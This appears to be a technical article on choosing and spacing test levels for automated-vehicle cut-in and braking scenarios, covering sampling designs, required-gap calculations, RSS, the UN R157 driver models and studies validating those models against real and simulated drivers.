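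Even a large grid can miss dangerous cases. In *Exploring the Range of Possible Outcomes by means of Logical Scenario Analysis*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) simulated a car turning right across a pedestrian's path, with three parameters and about 400 runs. The dangerous cases lay in a diagonal strip, where the car and pedestrian reached the crossing point at nearly the same time. A grid with spacing wider than the strip can miss much of it. Schütt and colleagues also cite work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed events more critical than any it contained.

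One of the three parameters in that simulation hardly affected the outcome. A grid of similar size would have had seven levels of each parameter, or 343 cells, and six of every seven cells would have nearly repeated an earlier result. Without that parameter, 400 runs would allow 20 levels of each of the other two. Testers can first look for such parameters with a few trial runs at the two ends of each range.

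### Nine runs instead of 81

Pairwise designs come from software testing. They assume that most faults are triggered by a single parameter value or a combination of two, so testing every pair of values at least once should be enough. For four parameters with three levels each, nine runs can cover every pair. The design below adds the test vehicle's speed and the intruder's sideways speed to the example grid.

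| Run | Merging distance (m) | Braking (m/s²) | Speed (km/h) | Sideways speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 120 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 2 | 120 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 80 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 25 | 8 | 100 | 0.5 |

In any two columns of an orthogonal array like this one, each of the nine possible pairs of values appears exactly once. Two of the four columns can be chosen in six ways, so the array covers 54 pairs. Each run covers six of them, so nine runs is the minimum. The reduction in runs grows with the number of parameters. For thirteen three-level parameters, 27 runs can cover every pair, while the full grid has 1.6 million cells.

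The array contains only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Suppose the test vehicle fails only when a car merges 5 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s² at a speed of 100 km/h. The array pairs 5 m with 8 m/s² only at 120 km/h, so the vehicle passes all nine runs.

Interactions can also make a parameter appear to have an effect when it has none. In the earlier example of time to collision after one second of braking, both cars start at the same speed, so the result depends on distance and braking but not on starting speed. Yet the three runs at 80 km/h average 2.6 s, the three at 100 km/h 3.4 s and the three at 120 km/h 4.9 s, which makes driving faster look safer. This happens because the nine runs can't separate the interaction between distance and braking from the effects of the other two columns.

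Pairwise designs suit categorical conditions, such as weather, lighting, lane markings and vehicle type, where the aim is to find a setting the software can't handle. They work much less well for distances, speeds and braking rates, because collisions usually depend on three or four such variables at once.

### Spreading the runs across the range

A grid tests few distinct values of each parameter relative to its number of runs. The nine runs of the example grid test three distances and three braking intensities. Latin hypercube sampling would divide each range into nine equal slices and place one run in every slice, so nine runs would test nine distances and nine intensities. If braking intensity turned out not to matter, the tester would still have results for nine different distances.

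That guarantee covers each parameter separately, so a sample could still pair the short distances with gentle braking and the long distances with hard braking, and contain no severe events. Complete pairing of this kind is very unlikely, but partial pairing is common. The usual remedy is to generate many samples and keep the one whose closest two points are furthest apart.

Low-discrepancy sequences spread the points over all the parameters together. Discrepancy measures unevenness: for any box within the ranges, it compares the share of points inside the box with the share of the volume that the box occupies, and takes the largest difference. A simple sequence of this type, the Halton sequence, splits one range into halves, quarters and eighths, and the other into thirds and ninths. For the example ranges, the first five events have these values:

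| Event | Merging distance (m) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 6.7 |

In a low-discrepancy sequence, each new run tends to fall in a part of the range that earlier runs left empty. The tester can stop after five runs or continue to 500 without discarding any, whereas a plain Latin hypercube requires the number of runs to be set in advance. With many parameters, the points in a basic sequence start to form stripes, so most software scrambles the digits to break them up.

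Neither the sequence nor the Latin hypercube reliably reaches the corners of the ranges, so the corners are worth adding by hand. The sequence does not include the harshest event, a distance of 5 m with braking at 8 m/s². A nine-run Latin hypercube has a one-in-nine chance of including a run that combines the slice of shortest distances with the slice of hardest braking.

For a simulation with more than three or four continuous parameters, a low-discrepancy sequence plus the corners of the parameter space is a sensible default. A grid is better for track tests in which a crew has to set up each distance physically, and for studies of people's reactions, which need to compare the same distance at different braking levels. Adaptive search, which uses early results to choose later runs, can start from either design.

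### What the spacing does

Equal steps in one unit are often unequal in another. The example distances give the following headways at three speeds.

| Merging distance | 80 km/h | 100 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.23 s | 0.18 s | 0.15 s |
| 15 m | 0.68 s | 0.54 s | 0.45 s |
| 25 m | 1.13 s | 0.90 s | 0.75 s |

A 10 m step changes the headway by 0.45 s at 80 km/h but only 0.30 s at 120 km/h. Even the mildest cell, 25 m at 80 km/h, has a headway of only 1.13 s, so the labels "near", "middle" and "far" all refer to short gaps.

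In recorded traffic, Stepien and colleagues found that the gap averaged 14.4 m in severe cut-ins, with a standard deviation of 4.8 m, and 47.1 m in normal ones. Gaps within two standard deviations of the severe average range from 4.8 to 24 m, which is almost exactly the range of the example grid. The grid therefore covers severe cut-ins well but doesn't include a typical one. A tester who wants a calm event for comparison needs a level near 50 m, which is a time gap of 1.8 s at 100 km/h.

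One option is to double the distance at each step. Levels of 5, 10, 20 and 40 m put two values at 10 m or less, where a few metres matter most, and the longest takes 1.44 s to cover at 100 km/h.

Levels can also follow the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions, which shifts considerably with closing speed. The European Commission's 2022 text lists the time to collision above which a fully automated vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. For vehicles without standing or unbelted passengers, the limits correspond to gaps of about 4 m when the test vehicle is 20 km/h faster, 13 m when it is 40 km/h faster and 27 m when it is 60 km/h faster. With fixed levels of 5, 15 and 25 m, the test vehicle would have to avoid a collision at all three levels when it is 20 km/h faster, at two when it is 40 km/h faster and at none when it is 60 km/h faster.

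The Japanese framework sets its test distances relative to the boundary. For cut-ins, the tester runs events on the boundary and 1 and 2 m beyond it on the preventable side, varying sideways speed in steps of 0.1 m/s. At 10 and 30 m beyond the boundary, steps of 0.5 m/s are enough. The tester also runs events on the unpreventable side, where a collision is allowed but the vehicle must keep trying to avoid it. The suggested distance there is 5 m short of the boundary, about one car length, because at much shorter distances the vehicles would tend to touch side to side or collide before the brakes took effect. For the 13 m limit above, these offsets give gaps of 8, 13, 14, 15, 23 and 43 m.

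Spacing levels closely around the boundary puts the runs where a verdict is most likely to change, but it relies on the driver model that sets the boundary. If the model is too cautious or too bold, all the closely spaced levels are in the wrong place. Vass, Mattas and colleagues similarly used FSM, one of the driver models that de Gelder and Op den Camp ran, to grade preventable cut-ins by difficulty in a test campaign. They aimed to represent varied and challenging traffic with a limited number of tests.

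### Levels in two published tests

Euro NCAP, the European consumer-rating programme for new cars, tests how a car responds when the vehicle ahead brakes. For years before the programme overhauled its protocols for 2026, this test covered every combination of two gaps and two braking intensities. FMVSS 127, the US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, fixes the speeds but allows any gap and braking intensity within set ranges.

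| | Euro NCAP, before 2026 | FMVSS 127 | Example grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of both cars | 50 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Gap | 12 or 40 m | any from 12 to 40 m | 5, 15 or 25 m |
| Headway | 0.86 or 2.88 s | 0.54 to 2.88 s | 0.18, 0.54 or 0.90 s |
| Braking intensity | 2 or 6 m/s² | any from 2.9 to 4.9 m/s² | 2, 5 or 8 m/s² |

The hardest event in the US test, a 12 m gap at 80 km/h with braking at 4.9 m/s², has almost the same headway and braking as the centre cell of the example grid. In Euro NCAP's test, the lead car brakes harder but the headway is longer. Neither test uses a gap close to the grid's 5 m row, because both are for ordinary cars with a driver and start from steady following, with no car cutting in.

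The two also differ in legal force. Euro NCAP awards ratings, and a poor one doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling the car. The European Commission's 2022 rules mention Euro NCAP's tests only as possible guidance for scenarios with crossing pedestrians and cyclists. Since Euro NCAP revises its protocols every few years, testers who borrow its levels should use the current edition.

FMVSS 127 is binding, but its compliance deadline hasn't arrived. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, adopted it in 2024 and tidied the wording of the lead-vehicle requirement that November in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the court put the case on hold the next month and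 that it was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may vary from its nominal value. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

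### Fixed points and free choice

When test points are fixed, engineers with limited time will tune the software for them, even with no intent to cheat. If the points are 12 and 40 m, performance at 25 m gets less attention. Passing the hardest point would be good evidence about milder ones if braking software always did better in easier events, but software often switches between strategies at some threshold and can perform poorly between the tested points.

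A rule that lets the tester choose any value in a range makes the whole range count. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can check them afterwards, so under FMVSS 127 a manufacturer has to be confident about every gap from 12 to 40 m. Suppose a vehicle fails in a share f of the range and the tester draws n points at random. The chance of finding at least one failure is

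$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a vehicle fails in a tenth of the range, testing it at five random points has a 41 per cent chance of exposing the failure, and testing it at twenty has an 88 per cent chance. Testing at four published points will not expose the failure if the manufacturer has tuned the vehicle to pass at those points.

Testing cars at different random points makes their scores harder to compare, because one car may draw harder points than another. This is awkward for a programme that ranks cars by score. The tester can avoid it by drawing the points after the designs are final and using the same points for every car in the comparison. The draw still has to be random, because if the tester always picks the hardest corner of the range, that corner soon becomes another fixed point.

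## Calculating how critical each combination is

Placing levels close to the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions only helps if the boundary is correct. For two cars in one lane, it can be calculated with simple mechanics as a distance in metres.

Criticality is how close an event comes to a collision, or how hard the collision is to avoid. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, lists more than thirty ways of measuring it, whether as a time, a distance, a braking rate or a probability. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that distances have the advantage of a built-in threshold. A gap is either long enough or it isn't, whereas someone has to decide how many seconds of time to collision are too few.

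### The required gap

The required gap is the smallest starting gap at which a braking test vehicle avoids hitting the vehicle ahead. Suppose both vehicles start at the same speed. The vehicle ahead slows by D at a constant rate L, then continues at its new speed. After a reaction time T, the test vehicle brakes at a constant rate E. The gap shrinks until the two speeds are equal, so the required gap is the distance lost by then.

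We can find that distance by comparing both braking vehicles with an imaginary third car that keeps going at the original speed. The gap shrinks by the difference between how far each vehicle falls behind that car.

If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, it usually reaches its final speed first. The test vehicle matches that speed at time T + D/E, having fallen behind by D²/(2E). By then the vehicle ahead has fallen behind by D²/(2L) during its braking and by a further D metres for every second since. The difference is

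$$s_{req} = D\,T + \frac{D^2}{2E} - \frac{D^2}{2L}, \quad \text{if } T + \frac{D}{E} \ge \frac{D}{L}$$

The sum D·T + D²/(2E) is the gap the test vehicle would need if the vehicle ahead stopped instantly. The last term of the full formula reduces this gap to account for the vehicle ahead slowing gradually.

If the vehicle ahead brakes gently for a long time, the test vehicle catches up in braking while the other is still slowing. The speeds are equal when L·t = E(t − T), which gives t = E·T/(E − L), and the distance lost by then is

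$$s_{req} = \frac{L\,E\,T^2}{2(E-L)}, \quad \text{if } T + \frac{D}{E} < \frac{D}{L}$$

D does not appear in this formula because the vehicles are closest before the vehicle ahead reaches its final speed. This case occurs only when the test vehicle brakes harder than the vehicle ahead, so the denominator is never zero.

### The example grid with two final speeds

For the test vehicle in the example grid, a reaction time of 0.75 s and braking of 6 m/s² are reasonable values, and one of the UN's driver models uses both. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly and that the test vehicle responds only to the merging car's braking, not to its lane change.

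For example, if the merging car brakes at 8 m/s² from 100 to 60 km/h, it slows by 11.1 m/s in 1.4 s. The test vehicle finishes slowing by the same amount after 0.75 + 1.85 = 2.6 s, so the formula for hard braking applies. The required gap is 8.3 + 10.3 − 7.7 = 10.9 m. The table gives all the required gaps, including those for a merging car that brakes to a standstill.

| Final speed of the merging car | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
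|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0.8 m | 6.3 m | 10.9 m |
| 0 km/h | 0.8 m | 8.4 m | 36.9 m |

With merging distances of 5, 15 and 25 m, two of the nine cells end in a collision when the merging car slows to 60 km/h. Both are in the 5 m row, at 5 and 8 m/s². When the merging car brakes to a standstill, four cells end in a collision, because every distance is now too short at 8 m/s². The final speed isn't one of the grid's axes, so readers of a test report that gives only merging distance and braking intensity couldn't tell which result to expect in the two cells that change.

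The final speed also limits which distances can produce a collision. Even if the merging car dropped to 60 km/h instantly, this test vehicle would need a gap of only 18.6 m to avoid hitting it, so no braking intensity can cause a collision in the 25 m row. If the merging car brakes at 9.8 m/s², about the most that tyres allow, the test vehicle needs 12.3 m, so the 15 m row can't produce a collision either. To test for collisions at the longer distances, a tester has to lower the final speed.

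For full stops, the boundary is 4.5 m/s² at a 5 m gap, 5.5 m/s² at 15 m and 6.4 m/s² at 25 m. All three values lie between the grid's gentlest and harshest levels, where the only level is 5 m/s². Adding levels at 5.5 and 6.5 m/s² would help more than adding one at 3 m/s².

The shortfall in a gap is a poor predictor of collision severity. In the full-stop events at 8 m/s², the idealised test vehicle hits the merging car with a speed difference of 25 km/h from a 5 m gap, 34 km/h from 15 m and 41 km/h from 25 m, because a longer gap gives the speed difference more time to build up. Beyond about 26 m the impact speed falls, reaching zero at 36.9 m. Some criticality measures therefore include severity, and a tester can include it by recording the impact speed of each collision.

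Real brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force. At the rate the UN regulation assumes, reaching 6 m/s² takes 0.47 s, which has almost the same effect as adding 0.24 s to the reaction time. This delay changes no verdict, but it raises the required gap for a full stop at 5 m/s² from 8.4 to 14.5 m, so the 15 m cell passes by only half a metre. The tester should measure how quickly the actual vehicle's brakes respond before relying on a verdict this close.

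### How hard the test vehicle has to brake

The required gap describes a whole event before it starts. To follow criticality during a run, a tester needs a measure that can be calculated at every moment. One option is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, the constant braking that would just prevent contact if it started now. If the vehicle ahead keeps its present speed u, a test vehicle travelling at v with a gap s needs

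$$a_{req} = \frac{(v-u)^2}{2s}$$

The required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With two seconds to collision, the test vehicle has to brake at 1.4 m/s² if the closing speed is 20 km/h, which passengers would hardly notice, and at 5.6 m/s² if it is 80 km/h, which is an emergency stop. UNECE uses a criterion of this type in its lane-keeping rules, where a collision risk counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it.

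The formula needs an extra term when the vehicle ahead is still braking. If the vehicle ahead brakes at L until the speeds are equal, the test vehicle must decelerate at L + (v − u)²/(2s). If it reaches its final speed earlier, the required deceleration is lower and takes a little more algebra to calculate. The next table lists the required deceleration alongside the earlier time-to-collision figures, one second after the merging car starts slowing to 60 km/h.

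| Merging distance | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 s, 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 s, 10 m/s² | 0.1 s, 40 m/s² |
| 15 m | 7.0 s, 1.8 m/s² | 2.5 s, 3.8 m/s² | 1.4 s, 5.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 12.0 s, 1.4 m/s² | 4.5 s, 2.4 m/s² | 2.6 s, 2.9 m/s² |

The measures rank the extremes the same way but differ on the order in between. A 5 m gap with gentle braking is more critical than a 15 m gap with braking at 5 m/s² by time to collision (2.0 s against 2.5 s), but clearly less critical by required deceleration (2.5 m/s² against 3.8 m/s²). Although the 5 m gap is tiny, the merging car is losing speed slowly, so a prompt, moderate response is enough.

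The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the test vehicle can achieve, so it exceeds 1 when braking is no longer enough. For the 5 m cell with gentle braking, it is 2.5/6, or 0.42. On a wet motorway where the tyres allow only 2.9 m/s², it rises to 0.86, while the time to collision remains 2.0 s. The brake threat number is therefore better than time to collision for a test set that varies the road surface, provided the tester knows the grip.

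Both measures depend on an assumption about what the vehicle ahead will do next. In the cell with 15 m and 8 m/s², the required deceleration is 2.9 m/s² if the merging car stops braking then, 5.3 m/s² if it slows to 60 km/h and 10.9 m/s² if it brakes to a standstill. The corresponding brake threat numbers are 0.48, 0.89 and 1.8. An analyst with the whole recording knows what the merging car did, but the vehicle's software had to decide without knowing. Two laboratories that make different assumptions can report different brake threat numbers for the same motion, so a pass/fail limit, such as the 0.8 used by de Gelder and Op den Camp, should be stated together with its assumption.

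### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to deal with an unknown future is to assume the worst. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of formal driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its safe following distance is the gap that prevents a collision even if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop:

$$s_{RSS} = v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

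Here ρ is the response time, a is the most the following vehicle might accelerate before it responds, b is the braking it guarantees and B is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. A negative result counts as zero. With a = 0, ρ = 0.75 s, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², this is the same calculation as the full-stop case in the example grid and gives 36.9 m at 100 km/h.

Other plausible values change the distance considerably. Allowing the follower to accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response raises it to 44.6 m, and also reducing the guaranteed braking to 4 m/s² raises it to 80 m. The formula compares only where the two vehicles would stop, so it works when the lead vehicle is assumed to brake at least as hard as the follower. If the lead vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the formula gives a distance of zero, but the required gap is 0.8 m.

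A situation can be critical by RSS but not by time to collision, or the reverse. A test vehicle following 25 m behind another at a steady 100 km/h has no time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, but is well inside the RSS distance. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 18 km/h with 7 m to go has a time to collision of only 1.4 s. With the first set of values it needs 5.8 m to respond and stop, so the approach is safe under RSS.

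Under RSS, all nine example cells start in a dangerous situation, whatever the merging car does afterwards. The safe distance therefore can't grade the cells by braking intensity, but it is useful for judging whether the test vehicle restores a proper gap after the merge. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* also points out that RSS, as a driver model, is limited to two responses, normal driving and full braking. Careful human drivers often ease off early and never need an emergency stop.

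### The careful drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

Approving a vehicle requires a standard for the test vehicle's reaction time and braking, because a manufacturer could otherwise choose values that make its own collisions count as unpreventable. Annex 3 of UN Regulation No. 157 provides two reference driver models for its three critical events, both meant to represent a competent and careful human. UNECE describes both models as guidance and expects automated vehicles to avoid some of the collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

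**Performance model 1.** This driver either does nothing or brakes fully. In a cut-in, the steps are as follows:

1. The other vehicle's centre moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk.
3. A further 0.75 s passes before braking can start.
4. The driver brakes if time to collision is below 2 s.
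5. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The annex also lists 0.85 g for the period after the two vehicles fully overlap.

In a cut-out, timing again starts when the departing vehicle is more than 0.375 m off centre, but the danger threshold is a headway of 2 s. In a braking event, timing starts when the lead vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². Read literally, this means the modelled driver does not notice a lead vehicle braking at 2 m/s², however close it is. The annex mentions following distance as a second factor but gives no value for this event, so software implementing the model needs an additional rule.

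According to the annex, this driver can avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g if the headway is 2 s. The required-gap formula supports this, though the margin is small at high speed. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the driver needs about 71.7 m with the build-up time included, and a 2 s headway provides 72.2 m.

**Performance model 2.** The Fuzzy Safety Model, which earlier comparisons call FSM, brakes in proportion to the danger. For a cut-in it first checks whether the paths will cross. The other vehicle must be ahead, slower and moving towards the test vehicle's lane, and it must be due to arrive before the test vehicle has passed it. In symbols, with sideways distance y, sideways speed w and vehicle lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the condition is

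$$\frac{y}{w} < \frac{s+\ell_1+\ell_2}{v-u} + 0.1$$

with times in seconds. In the earlier cut-in example, with a slower car 15 m ahead and 1.6 m to the side, the check is positive at sideways speeds above about 0.7 m/s.

The model then makes two checks on the gap. The proactive check tests whether the test vehicle could stop in time if the other vehicle braked at 7 m/s². After a reaction time of 0.75 s, the test vehicle can brake comfortably at 4 m/s² or at its maximum of 6 m/s². The score is 0 if comfortable braking is enough, with a small margin, and 1 if even maximum braking would be too late. Between these limits the score changes linearly, which is the "fuzzy" part.

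At a steady 100 km/h behind another car, the proactive score is 0 for gaps above 66 m and 1 for gaps below 32 m. Stepien, Thal and colleagues' normal cut-ins had an average gap of 47 m, for which the model would brake at 2.2 m/s² at this speed. All nine cells of the example grid start with gaps below 32 m, so once the model treats the merging car as the vehicle ahead, it applies comfortable braking at 4 m/s² even if the car never slows down.

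The critical check assumes that the other vehicle holds its present speed. If the test vehicle isn't yet braking and is closing at speed Δ, comfortable braking needs

$$0.75\,\Delta + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\times 4}$$

metres, and maximum braking needs the same expression with 6 in place of 4. At a closing speed of 40 km/h these distances are 23.8 and 18.6 m. Above the longer distance the critical score is 0, and below the shorter one it is 1.

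If the critical score is 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. Otherwise the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score, so at a gap of 21.2 m, halfway between the two distances, the driver brakes at 5 m/s². The model skips the check on crossing paths for cut-outs and braking events, and in a cut-out the driver can't start reacting until the departing vehicle is 0.375 m off centre.

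| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a cut-in | Other vehicle over 0.375 m off centre | Paths predicted to cross and gap too short |
| Further condition | Time to collision below 2 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s + 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking intensity | About 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² if cautious, up to 6 m/s² if critical |
| Build-up | 0.6 s to full braking | 12.65 m/s² per second |

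Model 2 has weaker brakes but often brakes much earlier. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, written by the model's developers, compares it with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. The paper found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable events and that Model 2 classified real traffic best, which led to its inclusion in the proposed amendment.

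The regulation's main text also contains a simpler rule for cut-ins. According to 2020 slides hosted by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, the test vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds Δ/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s when the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane, where Δ is the closing speed in m/s. Multiplying this limit by the closing speed gives the equivalent gap, which corresponds to a reaction time of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the gap is 14.2 m, about a metre more than the corresponding EU limit.

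### A merge that then brakes

The example grid doesn't fit neatly into the regulation's three events because the other car merges and then brakes. Model 1's result depends on whether the tester applies it to the merge or the braking.

In the cell with a 15 m gap, 8 m/s² deceleration and a final speed of 60 km/h, the collision is unpreventable if the tester treats it as a braking event. The driver in model 1 takes 1.15 s to recognise the braking and move to the pedal and, including the build-up, needs a gap of 16.4 m. The collision is preventable if the tester treats it as a cut-in and the merging car is already in the lane when it brakes. The 1.15 s delay is then already over, and the driver brakes when time to collision falls below 2 s, which is 0.8 s after the other car starts braking. Braking from that moment uses about 12 m of the 15 m gap. With a shorter gap, time to collision falls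 below 2 s sooner and the driver brakes earlier, so the required gap is about 9.4 m.

The cut-in version seems more realistic, since a careful driver who has just seen a car cut in would be ready for it to slow down. But the annex doesn't specify which version to use, so whoever writes the pass criterion has to choose before the first run.

### Amendments since 2023

The version of the regulation with both models took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarizes four later supplements, which cover data recording, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, and system status and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions the driver models. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a fifth supplement for the June 2026 vote. The source document for that supplement also amends rules on subjects as different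 as speed limiters and replacement brake parts, which suggests a general edit.

UN News reports that the separate UN rules for fully automated driving require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers will therefore still need a defensible account of what such a driver can do.

### Testing the models on real near-crashes

The developers of model 2 tested the models on everyday traffic, where drivers rarely come near the limit. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) used cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. The recordings came from a US project that fitted cameras and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers.

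A search of the project's database found 685 suitable events, only three of which were crashes. An earlier student project had reviewed 209 events and kept 51, excluding cases such as those where the driver steered away or was distracted. After further checks, 38 remained. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the other car's path from the video by hand because the radar data had gaps and sometimes mixed up vehicles.

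They then removed the human driver's response. From the moment the real driver began to brake, the simulated car kept a constant speed until one of the models applied the brakes. The other car followed its recorded path throughout. With no response at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash, and in the other 14 the cars missed each other.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
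| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |

When model 1 braked, it typically did so half a second later than the human. It crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response (13 per cent), and the real drivers had avoided all three crashes. With so few events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. The delay is better established because it appeared in 27 of the 34 events in which the model braked.

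In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly, and Olleja and colleagues attribute the crashes to the model's fixed delay. If a car has to move 1.6 m sideways to be in the way, it has 1.225 m left when it leaves the 0.375 m wandering zone. At 0.5 m/s this takes 2.5 s, so model 1 has more than a second to brake before the car is in its path. At 1.8 m/s it takes 0.7 s, but the model doesn't start braking until 1.15 s. Human drivers tend to respond faster when a situation is more urgent. Among the recorded drivers, 63 per cent braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35 per cent for model 1.

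Model 2 avoided every crash, typically braking 0.7 s before the human. In five events it braked more than 2 s earlier than the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Some of this early braking is the anticipation its developers wanted, but Olleja and colleagues think much of it is a reaction to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore. In the developers' own tests on everyday traffic, the model had also often responded to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

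The sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but this probably favours the humans only slightly, because crashes made up less than half a per cent of the original events. Other features of the sample suggest that the drivers were no better than average. Two-thirds were under 35, and most events in the database were identified by harsh braking or swerving, so drivers who spotted the danger early and slowed gently would often be missing. A model of a competent and careful driver should at least match these drivers.

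The study covers only cut-ins in which the driver braked, not lead-vehicle braking, where the models also differ. When de Gelder and Op den Camp replayed braking events, the driver model that uses model 1's approach collided far more often than FSM.

### What this means for the boundary

If a driver model reacts too slowly, too many events count as unpreventable. A vehicle could then hit a fast-moving car that ordinary drivers would have avoided, and its manufacturer could cite model 1 to excuse the collision. This is the more serious error for approval, and it most affects the severe end of a graded set.

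An overcautious model has the opposite effect. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and then, a second or two later, cuts in sharply. Model 2 may already have slowed because of the drift, so it avoids a collision that a careful human might not. The event then counts as preventable, so the automated vehicle has to do better than people. Many regulators would accept that, but a vehicle designed to imitate the model might also brake whenever a nearby car drifts, which would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

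Olleja and colleagues suggest making the response depend on urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed. They also mention a Waymo model in which the driver reacts when events contradict expectations. Until regulators adopt something better, a tester can run both UN models on every cell. The test vehicle must pass every cell that both models pass, and the cells that both fail are suitable for testing how well it reduces the impact speed. Where only one model passes, the tester should report results separately and look for recordings of human drivers in similar events.

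The disagreement also limits how finely the levels can usefully be spaced. For the merge at 8 m/s², the boundary was 10.9 m in the idealised calculation and about 9.4 or 16.4 m in model 1, depending on how the tester classified the event. The Japanese framework's test points 1 and 2 m from the boundary can show precisely where a vehicle starts to fail, but a difference of that size is too small to show much about whether a careful human would have avoided the collision.

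## Checking the levels against people's risk ratings

The required gap and the required deceleration describe how dangerous an event is mechanically. A study of comfort or trust also needs levels that feel different to the person in the car. Two cells that feel the same count as one level in such a study, however far apart their distances or braking rates are. Researchers usually check this by asking people to rate how risky each event feels. Psychologists call this rating perceived risk, and it can differ a lot from the real chance of a crash.

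### The example grid in a driving simulator

He and colleagues put 25 drivers, aged 24 to 76, in a simulator with the cockpit of a small Toyota and a 180-degree screen. The drivers supervised Level 2 automation, which steers and controls the following distance but needs a driver to watch the road throughout. They could brake or accelerate at any time, but they could not steer.

Each drive contained 20 events, about a minute apart. Every driver experienced ten different events twice, in random order. Nine were the merges in the example grid. In the tenth, the lead car braked at 8 m/s² from 25 m ahead and no vehicle merged. After each event, the experimenter asked the driver to rate, from 0 to 10, how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation. The drivers also squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel whenever they felt unsafe.

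The simulator recorded the smallest time headway in each event. These are the averages over both showings.

| Merging distance | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.14 s |
| 15 m | 0.48 s | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| 25 m | 0.84 s | 0.83 s | 0.80 s |

By this measure, the nine cells fell into only three levels, one for each distance. Braking intensity made a clear difference only in the harshest cell. The event without a merge, at 0.85 s, belongs with the 25 m row.

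Part of the reason is that the gap can shrink without shortening the headway when the test vehicle slows down. Gaps of 13.3 m at 100 km/h and 8 m at 60 km/h both give a headway of 0.48 s.

The events also seem to have been milder than their labels suggest. For the idealised test vehicle in the required-gap calculation, the smallest headway in the cell with 15 m and 8 m/s² would be about 0.25 s, roughly half the value recorded in the simulator. The simulated automation had a target headway of 1.2 s, so it would be expected to slow down as soon as it detected the merging car. The merging car slowed only in response to the car ahead of it.

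The 5 m row has a smaller discrepancy. At 100 km/h, a 5 m gap is a headway of 0.18 s, but two of the three recorded minimums are 0.22 s, so the cars must have been slightly further apart, or slower, than the design specified. Anyone who analyses ratings from such a study should use the recorded gaps.

### From the smallest gap to a rating

Three drivers came extremely close to the merging car in the harshest cell, and one of them thought there had been a collision. He et al. attribute these cases to the drivers' own braking and to random variation in the simulated control. They excluded the three drivers and 12 outlying ratings from the analysis, which reduced the 500 ratings to 428. That is defensible because an apparent crash can affect all later ratings, but it also means the results describe close calls that the automation clearly handled.

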